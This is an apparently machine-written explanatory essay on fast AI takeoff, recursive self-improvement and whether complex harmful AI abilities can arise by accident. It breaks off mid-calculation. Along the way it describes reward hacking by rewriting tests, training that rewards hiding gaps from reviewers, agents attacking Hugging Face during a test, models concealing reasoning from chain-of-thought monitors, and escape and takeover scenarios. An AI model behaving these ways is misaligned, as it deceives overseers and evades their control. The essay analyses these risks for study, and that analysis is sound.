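# Could AI rise suddenly and destructively, and does the difficulty of building it make accidental harm unlikely?

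## The two claims and the terms they use

Researchers have discussed since the 1960s whether artificial intelligence (AI) could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time, and whether such AI could do serious harm that nobody intended. People who disagree about this tend to start from different pictures of how machines acquire abilities. In one picture, AI is like an airliner, which nobody could build by accident because thousands of engineers have to specify its wings, engines and control software. In the other, abilities come from training. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text, can translate Portuguese or find a security flaw in a web browser even though nobody wrote code telling it how. Engineers learned how far such abilities went by testing the model after training.

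The engineering-difficulty argument is that a dangerous AI is very unlikely to arise by accident, because seriously harmful abilities are complex and people obtain complex abilities only by building them deliberately, as they do with airliners. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has defended a version of this view.

The fast-takeoff argument starts from language models. AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, and if they came to do most of it, each generation would help build a better one and years of progress could take months. Many people who hold this view also claim that training for capability produces goal-directed behaviour that no engineer specified, meaning a tendency to keep pursuing an outcome despite obstacles. This second claim is separate from the first, because AI could improve very fast and remain an obedient tool, or improve slowly and still pursue goals that nobody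 chose.

### Good's argument and its modern form

Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, published the original argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the later idea of a singularity to this passage. Good was hopeful about the prospect, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His condition was that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to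 keep it under control. He gave no argument that it would be docile comparable to his derivation of the explosion from the definition.

"Unquestionably" is a strong word, because a machine that can design a better machine still needs chips, electricity and time for experiments, and it may find each further improvement harder than the last. John von Neumann had already seen in the late 1940s that machines that build machines do not necessarily build more complex ones. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, return to his idea of a critical size of complexity. Below that size an automaton can construct only simpler automata, and above it the process can "become explosive". They argue that present language models are below a comparable threshold because a model lacks adequate access to a description of its own workings, and they offer this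 as an assessment of current designs, not as a theorem. The limit may matter less in practice, because it concerns a system that improves itself unaided, whereas an AI company uses many models, human staff, outside tests and new hardware together.

Most writers now use "recursive self-improvement" to mean that larger loop, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less. The current version of the argument is in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced models today. Because AI systems can run as many copies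 in parallel, automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, and the successors they help build would enlarge this workforce again. Chan and colleagues are less certain than Good was, writing that the feedback "could" overcome the frictions. Such a friction is a bottleneck, an input such as computing power or human judgement whose scarcity limits progress however much AI labour is available.

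### Sudden and destructive

Whether AI rises suddenly is a separate question from whether its rise is destructive. The scenarios below are invented, one for each combination. In this report, an agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps to complete a task.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | AI systems take over AI research. Within six months their successors escape the company's control and disable the networks that people would need to stop them. | The same six months produce systems that stay under control, and laboratories gain a decade of medical research at once. |
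| Slow | Over twenty years, banks and power companies hand their decisions to agents that share one undetected flaw. A rare event then triggers it everywhere. | AI improves over several decades, as electric motors did, and people repair most faults while the stakes are still small. |

Harm from AI may be deliberate. Accidental harmful AI means an AI system that does serious harm which neither its developers nor its users intended, so the term excludes a system that a gang uses to shut down a hospital. Many public warnings cover both kinds of harm. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report on the paper by Chan and colleagues, they describe three groups of risk: capabilities that advance faster than society can adapt, the loss of human oversight over automated research, and the concentration of power in one company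 or state. Only the loss of oversight is clearly accidental. A company that exploits its lead, or an attacker who uses AI against a power grid, acts on purpose. Evidence that AI will improve fast is a reason to worry about all three groups, but by itself it does not show that an accident is likely.

### Why speed matters to harm

Speed affects harm because people need time to correct errors. They have to notice the fault, find its cause, convince colleagues that it matters, repair it and get the repair to everyone who runs the system.

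Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026 after a 24-hour internal review, the first it had held. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a public report on its abilities and safety tests, followed six weeks later, on 7 April. It covers problems in the company's safety processes that Anthropic found after staff had begun to use the model. If a year of AI progress took one month, those six weeks would span well over a year of progress, and the report would describe a model several generations old.

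Fixing problems can lag further behind than finding them. Mythos Preview found thousands of bugs in operating systems, browsers and other common software, and Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reported Anthropic's estimate that 99% of them were still unpatched. Governments move more slowly than software maintainers, which explains the warning from Chan and colleagues that Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

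A slower rise is not always safer. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents the case for gradual progress that starts soon, which it identifies as an assumption behind OpenAI's strategy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A gradual rise gives people time to experiment with weaker systems and learn from their failures. It also gives more companies and states time to build powerful systems, and the overall risk may depend on the least careful of them.

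### Measuring a takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts between days and about a year, which is too short for institutions to react as they usually do. Other writers define the term differently. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" if it took minutes to days, "moderate" if it took months or years, and "slow" if it took decades or centuries. On his scale an eight-month takeoff is moderate, although few legislatures could pass a law in that time.

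Neither definition fixes a starting point, because "human-level" has no agreed threshold. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test that anyone could apply to economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. The same holds for an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, and so on. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double; a four-year doubling requires about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling 100%. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval starts, because otherwise any one-year doubling would fall within a four-year doubling and every takeoff would count as slow.

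A simplified case shows where the line falls. Let human output stay at 1, let AI output be a perfect substitute for it, and let AI output A grow by a factor g every year. The first one-year doubling begins when

1 + gA = 2(1 + A), that is, when A = 1/(g − 2).

If AI output triples each year (g = 3), then A = 1 when the one-year doubling begins. World output has by then risen from about 1 to 2, almost entirely within the preceding four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes the four-year doubling, so takeoff is just barely slow. If AI output grows tenfold each year, A is only 1/8 when the one-year doubling begins. The economy has grown by an eighth without a four-year doubling, so takeoff is fast. Christiano's definition of "slow" therefore still includes an economy in which AI output almost triples every year.

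History offers few examples of anything faster. Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term course of AI, searched estimates of gross world product for periods in which output doubled in n years before it had ever doubled in 4n years. He found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Figures for prehistoric output are rough guesses, so this is weak evidence that economies can accelerate so abruptly, though it supports that view more than the opposite one. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts Christiano's own probability of a fast takeoff at about a third.

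The test can mislead because economic output can lag behind what AI is able to do. A company may keep a powerful system to itself, regulators may delay its use, and an AI system could defeat its overseers in a year when world output grew by its usual 3%. Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI progress, therefore tracks what AI can do. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of his work, he expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. The blog compares this path to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but far too steep to ski down. A takeoff is "gradual" if it has no sudden jumps, even if it takes only a few years.

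### How engineers make a model

Judging whether an ability can appear by accident requires knowing which parts of a model people specify. Engineers first design a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and gather data. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined publicly available internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, then removed duplicates and filtered the result.

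The next step is pretraining. A program gives the network a stretch of text, and the network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If p is the probability it computed for the token that actually comes next, the error is −log p, which is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows large as p shrinks. The program then shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Suppose some of the text gives a sentence in Portuguese and then in English. A network that can translate will predict the English half with less error, so changes to the weights that improve translation tend to accumulate, even though the engineers wrote only the formula for the error and the rule for changing the weights, and nothing about Portuguese.

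Post-training turns this predictor of text into an assistant. Anthropic aims at the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution, and it pays workers to choose between outputs and to probe for unsafe ones. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a program changes the model's weights according to a score. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the variant behind many recent gains in coding and mathematics. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and the next round of training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. People choose the problems and write the checker, but they don't specify how the model should reach the answer. Salvaggio doubts that this leads to recursive self-improvement, because getting better at checkable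 tasks need not improve the judgement that research requires.

Finally, engineers connect the model to tools. When the model outputs a command, surrounding software runs it and returns the result to the model as text, and this repeats until the task ends. People choose the agent's tools and permissions, but the model generates the sequence of commands.

### Three kinds of accident

The simplest accident is a malfunction, in which a system fails at something it usually does. For example, a model that drafts prescriptions might write 50 milligrams when the doctor meant 5. Such errors can kill, and the damage depends largely on what people have connected the system to. The airliner comparison fits malfunctions well. A broken airliner crashes rather than turning into a working bomber, because random faults destroy complex abilities far more easily than they create them.

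A system with a wrongly specified goal performs well at something other than what people intended. Suppose engineers reward a coding model whenever a program passes its tests. The model can earn the same reward by rewriting the tests as by fixing the program. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. The difficulty of building a competent system gives little protection here, because the engineers built the competence on purpose. Protection has to come from a score that closely matches what people intended, or from people who catch the mismatch.

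An accident can also begin with an ability that nobody planned. Mythos Preview is the clearest recent example. Anthropic reports that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers without human help. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had not trained it on security tasks, and the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and found significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, as reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. These tests confirm the ability, but the explanation of its origin comes only from Anthropic.

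The case counts against the premise that each complex ability needs its own deliberate design. A defender of the engineering-difficulty argument can fairly reply that finding flaws in code is closely related to writing code, a skill Anthropic spent heavily to train, and that the institute had watched cyber skills improve since 2023. Although the ability was unplanned, it could have been foreseen.

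People guard a system according to what they believe it can do, so an unplanned ability, though harmless in itself, makes their precautions obsolete. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests might be able to break into the server that stores them. If its developers don't suspect this, they see no reason to block that route to a high score.

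## The argument that complex harmful abilities do not arise by accident

An unplanned skill at breaking into software is a long way from the power to defeat everyone who would try to stop its use. The engineering-difficulty argument depends on that distance. Its steps are:

1. Serious harm on a large scale requires many abilities at once, such as planning, deception, hacking and control of physical equipment.
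2. Each of these abilities is hard to engineer, and people obtain it only by working towards it.
3. An error in a complex system usually breaks the system and almost never adds an ability.
4. An AI system that nobody meant to be dangerous is therefore very unlikely to have all the abilities that serious harm requires.

The conclusion "very unlikely" comes from multiplying probabilities. If each ability is unlikely to arise by accident, the whole set seems far less likely to. Defenders of the argument emphasize different steps, and some add that testing by engineers is a further barrier.

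### Versions of the argument

Rodney Brooks, co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, argued in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014) that a malevolent AI would be very hard to build. He thought iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner was perhaps the most autonomous robot then in use. It has three redundant methods for detecting the edge of a staircase, and it circles over a dirty spot until its sensors stop detecting dirt. Yet it treats people like any other obstacle and has no representation of a house. Brooks argued that a malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools with which to out-manipulate people, and enough insight into humans to outwit them. He judged each of these harder to achieve than a winged vehicle that can land on a branch, which engineers had only recently built after more than a century of flight. He expected the work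 to occupy thousands of scientists and engineers for, "most likely, centuries".

The computer scientist Cal Newport made a similar case in 2026, when language models could already do much that Brooks had thought remote. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that nobody knows how to build an AI too capable for people to control, that many key innovations are missing, and that larger language models will not supply them. He accepts that accidents happen. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in the summer of 2026, he blamed reckless engineering. OpenAI had taken a common technology, removed restrictions and released many copies into a poorly secured environment. Newport compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one wins a navigation contest.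 He expects more "cyber mayhem" of this kind but no catastrophe.

Newport's position is weaker than the original argument because it allows for serious harm that nobody intended and rules out only the largest harms. Harm caused by negligence is still accidental, as when a chemical plant explodes because its managers skipped inspections.

Alexander Kruel, a blogger who debated the subject online in the early 2010s, set out the argument more explicitly, in ten steps. His central premise was that the unintended effects of a designed program are chaotic, so they don't add up to intelligent behaviour. For example, Mathematica, a program for symbolic mathematics, will not prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, by accident if nobody has programmed it to. An AI could therefore outwit humanity, he argued, only if its makers had set out to give it that ability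 and succeeded. Makers that skilled would also have succeeded in getting it to do what they intended, so almost all dangerous AIs would be the deliberate work of malicious people.

Kruel supported this by arguing that each generation of software is better than the last at interpreting what its users mean and at doing it. He said that anyone who fears an accidental catastrophe has to explain why some later generation would be superb at interpreting what users mean but catastrophically worse at doing it. He admitted, however, that general intelligence might be both capable and unfriendly if it came from evolutionary search or from imitating the brain.

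Richard Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, attacked a well-known thought experiment in which people program an AI to make humans happy and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He considered such a system so incoherent as to be extremely implausible. He argued that an AI confused enough to read the instruction that way would be too confused about everything else to become powerful. He thought it would more probably detect the incoherence in its design and modify itself to be more stable and probably safer.

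In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker added the point about testing. He mocked the idea that people could be gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI yet foolish enough to give it control of the world without checking how it worked. Engineers, he argued, develop a technology in increments, test it before they use it, and keep adjusting it for safety. His claim could hold even if dangerous abilities arose by accident, as long as the tests caught them.

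In 2023 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal combined several of these ideas in what he called the bullseye framework. It responds to a common argument for pessimism, that only a tiny fraction of all possible minds have aims compatible with human survival, so a new mind will almost certainly miss the target. titotal replied that developers don't draw minds at random. They push a system towards the target throughout its development, and would soon discard one that screams profanities at everybody. He then applied the same reasoning to capability. Most possible minds, including those of the about eight billion people alive today, could not conquer the planet. In this framework, the outcome depends on whether AI hits the bullseye of having no wish to kill or enslave humanity before it hits the bullseye of being able to.

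A system that has neither the wish nor the power to conquer humanity is a flawed tool. A hostile system too weak to conquer humanity produces a "warning shot", a failed attack after which people tighten security and spend more on safety. titotal expects AI to stay in these two categories for a very long time, because conquest involves problems that no amount of calculation can solve. For example, solving the Schrödinger equation, which governs the behaviour of atoms, exactly for even a handful of atoms takes an impossible amount of memory. An AI planning to build a new weapon would therefore have to experiment, which takes time and gives people a chance to notice.

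### Multiplying the probabilities

Suppose that a catastrophe requires ten abilities and that a given AI system has a 50% chance of having each one. If the ten are independent, the chance that it has them all is

0.5¹⁰ = 1/1024, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that developers find a training method that improves reasoning in general, and that a system trained this way has each ability with probability 90%. To keep the overall chance of each ability at 50%, the probability q without the new method has to satisfy

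0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × q = 0.5, so q ≈ 0.33.

If the abilities are independent once it is settled whether the method exists, the chance of all ten is

0.3 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.7 × 0.33¹⁰ ≈ 0.105 + 0.00001, or about 10%.

An expert who studied any one ability alone would put its chance at 50% in both cases. Yet the chance of all ten is about a hundred times higher in the second case, and almost all of that chance comes from the possibility of a common cause. Even if the new method has only a 3% chance, the chance of all ten abilities is about 1.1%, more than ten times the figure if the abilities were independent. The result also depends on how much the method helps. If it had a 30% chance but raised the chance of each ability to 70% instead of 90%, the chance of all ten would be about 0.9%.

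Independence is a poor approximation for a language model's abilities, because one set of weights produces all the model's output. It is a reasonable approximation for abilities that separate teams build, such as a car's brakes and radio, where improving one does not improve the other. In a language model, a change that improves reasoning can help the model debug a program, plan a budget or write a persuasive letter. OpenAI's GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at almost everything GPT-3 could do imperfectly. Mythos Preview's unplanned skill at finding security flaws fits the same pattern.

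titotal has a counterargument based on specialists. The winner of an Olympic triathlon is seldom the best swimmer, cyclist or runner in the world, and would lose a relay to a team made up of those three. Dedicated chess programs likewise crush ChatGPT at chess. If specialised systems keep winning, no single AI will lead in every field, and the most powerful AI products may be collections of specialists under a modest managing program. That does make it less likely that one model has every ability. It offers less reassurance about the collection, which a company would have assembled precisely so that all the abilities were available in one place.

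Some of a model's abilities are also more closely correlated than others. Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, an essay he wrote as OpenAI's chief scientist, reports that current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than those that are hard to measure. Programming and mathematics should therefore tend to improve together, since a computer can check the answers. The ability to win a suspicious official's trust over several months is much harder to score and may lag well behind. A list of requirements that includes both types falls somewhere between the two calculations.

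The calculation also assumes that every ability on the list is indispensable. Pachocki argues that AI does not have to match all human abilities to be very useful or very dangerous, because it "just needs to surpass enough of them". If any seven of the ten abilities were enough, the chance would be 176/1024, or about 17%, even if each ability had an independent 50% chance of arising. Substitutes are easy to imagine, since a system without hands could pay a person to do physical work.

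A low probability for one system can also mislead when there are many systems. If each of a thousand unrelated systems had about a 0.1% chance of having all ten abilities, there would be about a 62% chance that at least one had them all. But developers use similar methods and data, so if one model lacks an ability, most of its contemporaries probably lack it too. This correlation favours the sceptics, because a thousand models amount to far fewer than a thousand independent attempts.

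Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, and the examples don't show how likely a catastrophe is. Harm may still require many abilities, and each may be hard to build, but the examples show that a tiny probability doesn't follow. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate abilities requires a reason to think they arise independently, and the evidence mostly suggests that general-purpose training produces them in groups.

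### Abilities that nobody designed

Brooks's opponents can also use his example of landing on a branch. Engineers took a long time to do it because they first had to work out the equations for how a wing behaves as it stalls. Birds have done it for millions of years without equations, because natural selection preserved the variations that worked.

A person who builds an ability by hand has to know how it works. A search requires only a way to score attempts and a procedure for producing new ones, so it can find something its author didn't know was there. In *All roads lead to disaster*, Barretto describes simulated creatures that exploited a rounding error in the physics software to catapult themselves across the screen. The anecdote comes from a personal blog and the creatures were harmless, but it is a counterexample to Kruel's premise that unintended consequences are merely chaotic, because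 the flaw led to a highly effective way of moving.

Training a neural network is a search of this kind. Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Engineers study how the finished system works much as neuroscientists study a brain. He calls the largest training runs experiments and says their results sometimes surprise the people who run them. He has better access to such results than almost anyone, but he doesn't list the surprises, so outsiders cannot judge how large they were.

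If Pachocki's description is right, present AI falls largely under the exception that Kruel allowed for evolution. Kruel made the exception because evolution can produce competence without anyone having encoded an intention to produce it. Training can do the same, although a training program computes which way to adjust the weights instead of waiting for lucky mutations. Brooks's own example of failed progress is the Cyc project, in which Doug Lenat's team spent twenty years writing millions of logical sentences about the everyday world. Brooks saw no system that had gained even a simple understanding from them. Language models have since learned to answer ordinary questions about that world from predicting text, and Pachocki reports that current ones operate computers, collaborate with people and carry out research projects.

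Deliberate effort still influences which abilities appear. Pachocki says that OpenAI could probably make its models better at mathematical research by concentrating on it, but has prioritized automating AI research instead. The strong version of the design premise, that every complex ability needs its own design, fails. A weaker version, that abilities tend to grow where developers spend money and effort, is compatible with what is known about Mythos Preview, given its training in code.

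The weaker version of the argument offers limited comfort because developers are already working on most of the abilities that a dangerous system would need. Companies want AI that can plan a long project, persuade customers, coordinate thousands of workers, find holes in a network and invent new technology. These abilities would also help somebody seize power. Even if people obtain complex abilities only by working towards them, it doesn't follow that harmful abilities are rare, since people may build an ability for good reasons and never intend the harm that results from it.

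The remaining claim is that the necessary abilities are very far away. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of highly capable AI, answered Brooks in January 2015 in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. It called his point about flight, that more computing power alone need not produce intelligence, "entirely correct", but objected to his confidence about the date. Someone in 1850 who knew the long record of failed flying machines could reasonably doubt that one would work within sixty years, but had no good grounds for saying that flight was centuries away, because not knowing how to do something doesn't show that it is distant. The same objection applies to Newport. If researchers have no idea how to build a superintelligent machine, they are in a poor position to count the innovations still missing.

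AI also does not necessarily need to improve itself rapidly to be dangerous. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* argues that an artificial general intelligence could pose serious risks even if its first version was already close to the best that anyone could build. The essay assumes a system without safeguards and with an explicitly harmful goal, so it addresses how much ability is enough for harm, but not how a system could come to have a harmful goal that nobody wanted it to have.

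### Errors that leave competence intact

The premise that errors break complex systems is true of some faults, but an error in a system's goal doesn't have to make the system any less competent at pursuing it. A sat-nav with a corrupt map gives bad directions wherever the driver wants to go. If someone types the wrong town into a working sat-nav, it still gives excellent directions to that town.

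MIRI made this the centre of its reply to Brooks, who had argued that AI would not be a threat because it would lack the human-like intentions that malevolence requires. MIRI answered that an AI could be dangerous without hatred or consciousness if it was good at planning and indifferent to people. Its example was Knight Capital, a trading firm whose defective code made millions of automated trading decisions in 45 minutes in 2012 and lost the firm $440 million before tax. The code traded efficiently, but the programmers had not intended the trades.

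Knight Capital's losses are good evidence that a faulty program can be effective enough to do great damage. They are weaker evidence that one could cause a catastrophe, because the programmers had deliberately built the ability to trade at high speed, the firm itself bore the loss, and the software had no way to stop a person from switching it off.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose reply to Brooks is quoted by MIRI, explained why more competence can make a wrong goal more harmful. Suppose a system optimises a function of n variables, but the objective depends on only k of them. It will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the solution that best meets the system's objective may be terrible for them.

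For example, a hospital's scheduling program divides a nurse's day into x hours of work and y hours of rest, so that x + y = 24, and its score counts only x. A weak program that tries a handful of rosters might stop at 14 hours of work, which is bad but survivable. A perfect optimiser reaches the highest score, at x = 24 and y = 0, and leaves no rest. Rest falls to zero because every hour of it means one less hour of work. If rest and work didn't compete, cutting rest wouldn't raise the score.

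How far this generalises depends on how hard a system optimises. titotal objects that many arguments for catastrophe assume a fanatical maximiser, such as an AI that wants as many paperclips as the universe can hold. An AI told to "make a reasonable number of paperclips by Friday" has no reason to conquer anything. In the hospital, a score that gave full marks to any eight-hour shift would remove the pressure towards 24 hours. People who write objectives can include limits of this kind, so Russell's point becomes a warning about the limits they forget.

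Kruel and Loosemore raised a different objection, that a highly intelligent system would surely know that the hospital wanted its nurses to sleep. It probably would, but a system can know what somebody wants without being disposed to act on it. A con artist, for example, may understand a victim's wishes better than the victim's family does. If training has shaped a system to select actions by their score, understanding the hospital's wishes better will not by itself change the score.

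Experience with language models partly supports each side. Kruel was right that software would become much better at working out what people mean, and developers now train it to act accordingly. Pachocki describes a common method in which an evaluator, usually another AI, judges whether a model's actions agree with written principles, and training rewards the ones that do. He says this can be very effective in the average case but brittle in situations the training did not cover. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents respected the rule against manipulating people but broke other rules that they had encountered in different settings. Keeping that rule suggests that the agents did not simply ignore their makers' wishes, but the attack shows that they did not reliably act on their understanding of them.

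Pachocki also describes how a model can go wrong after being trained on material that encourages well-intentioned thinking. If developers then train it hard enough to achieve very difficult objectives, it can learn motivated reasoning, using thoughts that seem principled to justify whatever achieves the objective. Loosemore expected an intelligent AI to find the contradictions in its design and resolve them safely. Pachocki's account suggests that an AI can also resolve them unsafely, because training may reward it for finding clever excuses.

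MIRI's argument has a gap when applied to language models, because a model's tendencies and skills depend on the same weights and bad training could damage both. In 2015 it was natural to imagine an AI with its goal written in one part of the code and its planner in another, so that an error in the goal would leave the planner intact. Still, reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task, shows that a single trained network can combine a faulty target with competent behaviour. The premise that errors break things is therefore not true in general, although it describes random faults well.

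None of this shows that a system with a wrong goal would try to gain power over people. In a passage that MIRI quotes, Pinker argued that intelligence is the ability to attain goals and does not supply them, and that the wish to dominate comes from the evolutionary history of one primate species. MIRI agreed that intelligence and final goals are separate, but replied with instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation.

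### Three remaining obstacles to an accidental catastrophe

Sceptics can concede all of this and still argue that a catastrophe is unlikely. One reason is that training strengthens only what improves the score. No company gives a model points for disabling a power grid, so that skill has to come as a by-product of training for something else. Such training does not help with an ability far from anything in the training data, such as steady hands in a biology laboratory. This is the weaker form of the design premise, and it does narrow the range of likely accidents.

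However, the score can be wrong. Cold Takes' *Why Would AI Aim to Defeat Humanity* points out that people who rate an AI's behaviour are sometimes misinformed or confused, so they will occasionally penalise an accurate answer and reward one that deceived them. Suppose a model summarises contracts and a tired reviewer gives higher marks to summaries that sound complete. A summary that hides a gap then scores better than one that discloses it, and training reinforces hiding gaps, though nobody intended to reward deception. Limiting training to what people measure is therefore a safeguard only to the extent that they measure what they mean to.

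Getting access is a stronger obstacle, since even a brilliant plan to contaminate a water supply is harmless if the planner cannot reach the water. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI spreads slowly wherever safety is critical. Its evidence includes about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, usually simple regression on a few hand-picked features, and more complex methods were rare. Institutions in these areas don't hand important decisions to a new model within weeks of its release.

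This evidence is about access that institutions choose to grant. We can infer little from it about access that a system gains by breaking in, or about software companies, which adopt AI much faster. Newport himself notes that millions of software developers use agents every day. Pachocki forecasts that agents will be able to get into all but the most secure infrastructure and affect much of the world without a physical body, by bargaining with people, tricking them or blackmailing them into helping. The obstacle is weakest where physical access isn't needed. Laboratories, weapons and locked buildings still require it, while a bank's computers are already connected to a network. Brooks had allowed for "other tools" besides dexterous hands, and an internet connection may be a sufficient tool for many kinds of harm.

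The best remaining reply, which doesn't depend on difficulty, is that if AI improves gradually, weak systems will fail before strong ones do, and engineers will learn from the failures. Aviation became safe this way, through a long series of crashes and investigations. titotal adds that a hostile AI may be unable to wait until it is strong enough to win, because a more powerful rival with different goals could appear first. Some would therefore attack too early, and one open attempt would alert the whole world. The objections about common causes, trained abilities and wrong goals don't refute this argument, because its conclusion is that people will stop the early dangerous systems, not that none will arise.

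Pinker's confidence in testing depends on people noticing the failures. OpenAI's main method for doing so is to monitor the intermediate steps that its reasoning models write out before they act. It has tried to avoid rewarding or penalising these steps, so that training gives a model no direct incentive to hide a bad plan in them. According to Pachocki, this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down. Pachocki doesn't regard these problems as insurmountable, but Pinker's argument assumes that tests improve at least as fast as the systems.

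People also have to repair what they find before the next system makes the repair obsolete. MIRI quotes the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, who says this work tends to lag because researchers have little interest in securing a capability until someone has shown that it works, and because security costs money without adding anything customers can see. In one of titotal's optimistic scenarios, almost every early AI is hostile and almost none is capable of conquest. Failed rebellions lead to redesigns, and the odds that a new system is friendly rise from one in a million to one in a thousand and then to one in two. The numbers are invented, but the scenario needs several rounds of failure, research and rebuilding. If each round took two years, a fast takeoff, which lasts a year at most, would be over before engineers had finished the first.

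## Whether greater capability brings goal-directed behaviour

How many times engineers can safely try to repair an AI system depends partly on whether it pursues goals. Unlike a faulty tool, which does its damage and stops, a system with the wrong goal keeps pursuing it and may work around the repair. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe expect systems to become more goal-directed as they become more capable, whether or not anyone intends it.

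### Weak and strong goal-directedness

A weakly goal-directed system finishes an assigned task despite obstacles. For example, if an AI agent is told to book a flight to Oslo and the airline's website crashes, it buys the ticket through another site and then stops. A strongly goal-directed system has a stable aim that it pursues whatever its current task. If its aim were to cut travel costs, it might leave a planned conference trip out of the minutes when asked to write up a meeting.

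The extreme case is a utility maximiser. It gives every possible outcome o a number u(o) and always takes the action a with the highest expected value,

Σ P(o | a) u(o),

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if it takes action a, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that no physical system can do this exactly, because the calculation is intractable. Grace, who writes for AI Impacts, describes a spectrum instead. A thermostat is near one end. A better one also opens the windows, and one much further along might upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire, all to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Near the thermostat's end she imagines a robot made of a huge number of if-then rules, which tidies a house reliably but never looks for a new way to do it.

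Arguments that AI will be dangerous usually concern highly goal-directed systems. Grace objects that the evidence often concerns milder goal-directedness. She lists three reasons to expect goal-directed AI: it is economically valuable, training may produce it unintentionally, and, according to coherence arguments, a system with some goal-directedness may develop more.

### What buyers want

A goal-directed system saves its user the work of planning, because the user can name an objective and leave the system to work out the steps. Grace accepts this but doubts that buyers want as much goal-directedness as possible. If systems that come close to maximising an objective cause disasters whenever that objective is slightly wrong, their customers will notice smaller versions of the same problem and choose less goal-directed systems. She observes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules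 to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. She concedes that the market would still settle on more goal-directedness than is good for society, because some of the side effects harm people other than the buyer.

The best reply is that some tasks are too hard for familiar methods. Familiar methods are enough to drive a car from one town to another, but if every known treatment for a disease has failed, a system that reliably cures it has to find a new one. Competition also makes tasks harder, as when both parties in an election use AI. Buyers with such tasks want a system that searches for unfamiliar methods, and some of those methods will involve actions that people would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

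This extends the demand well beyond Grace's tidying robot, but not to strong goal-directedness, because a system could search widely for a cure without having any aim outside that project.

### Why training on long tasks rewards persistence

Grace objects to the second route because nobody has established how strongly training pushes systems towards goal-directedness, or how much goal-directedness a disaster would require. In 2022 she guessed that machine learning produced something closer to a bundle of reflexes, but she added that the systems of the time were not the ones people worried about. Longer tasks might change this, for reasons a simple calculation shows.

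Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the task. It completes a 100-step task with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

If it recovers from half its errors, each step fails only 0.5% of the time, and the probability rises to

0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61%.

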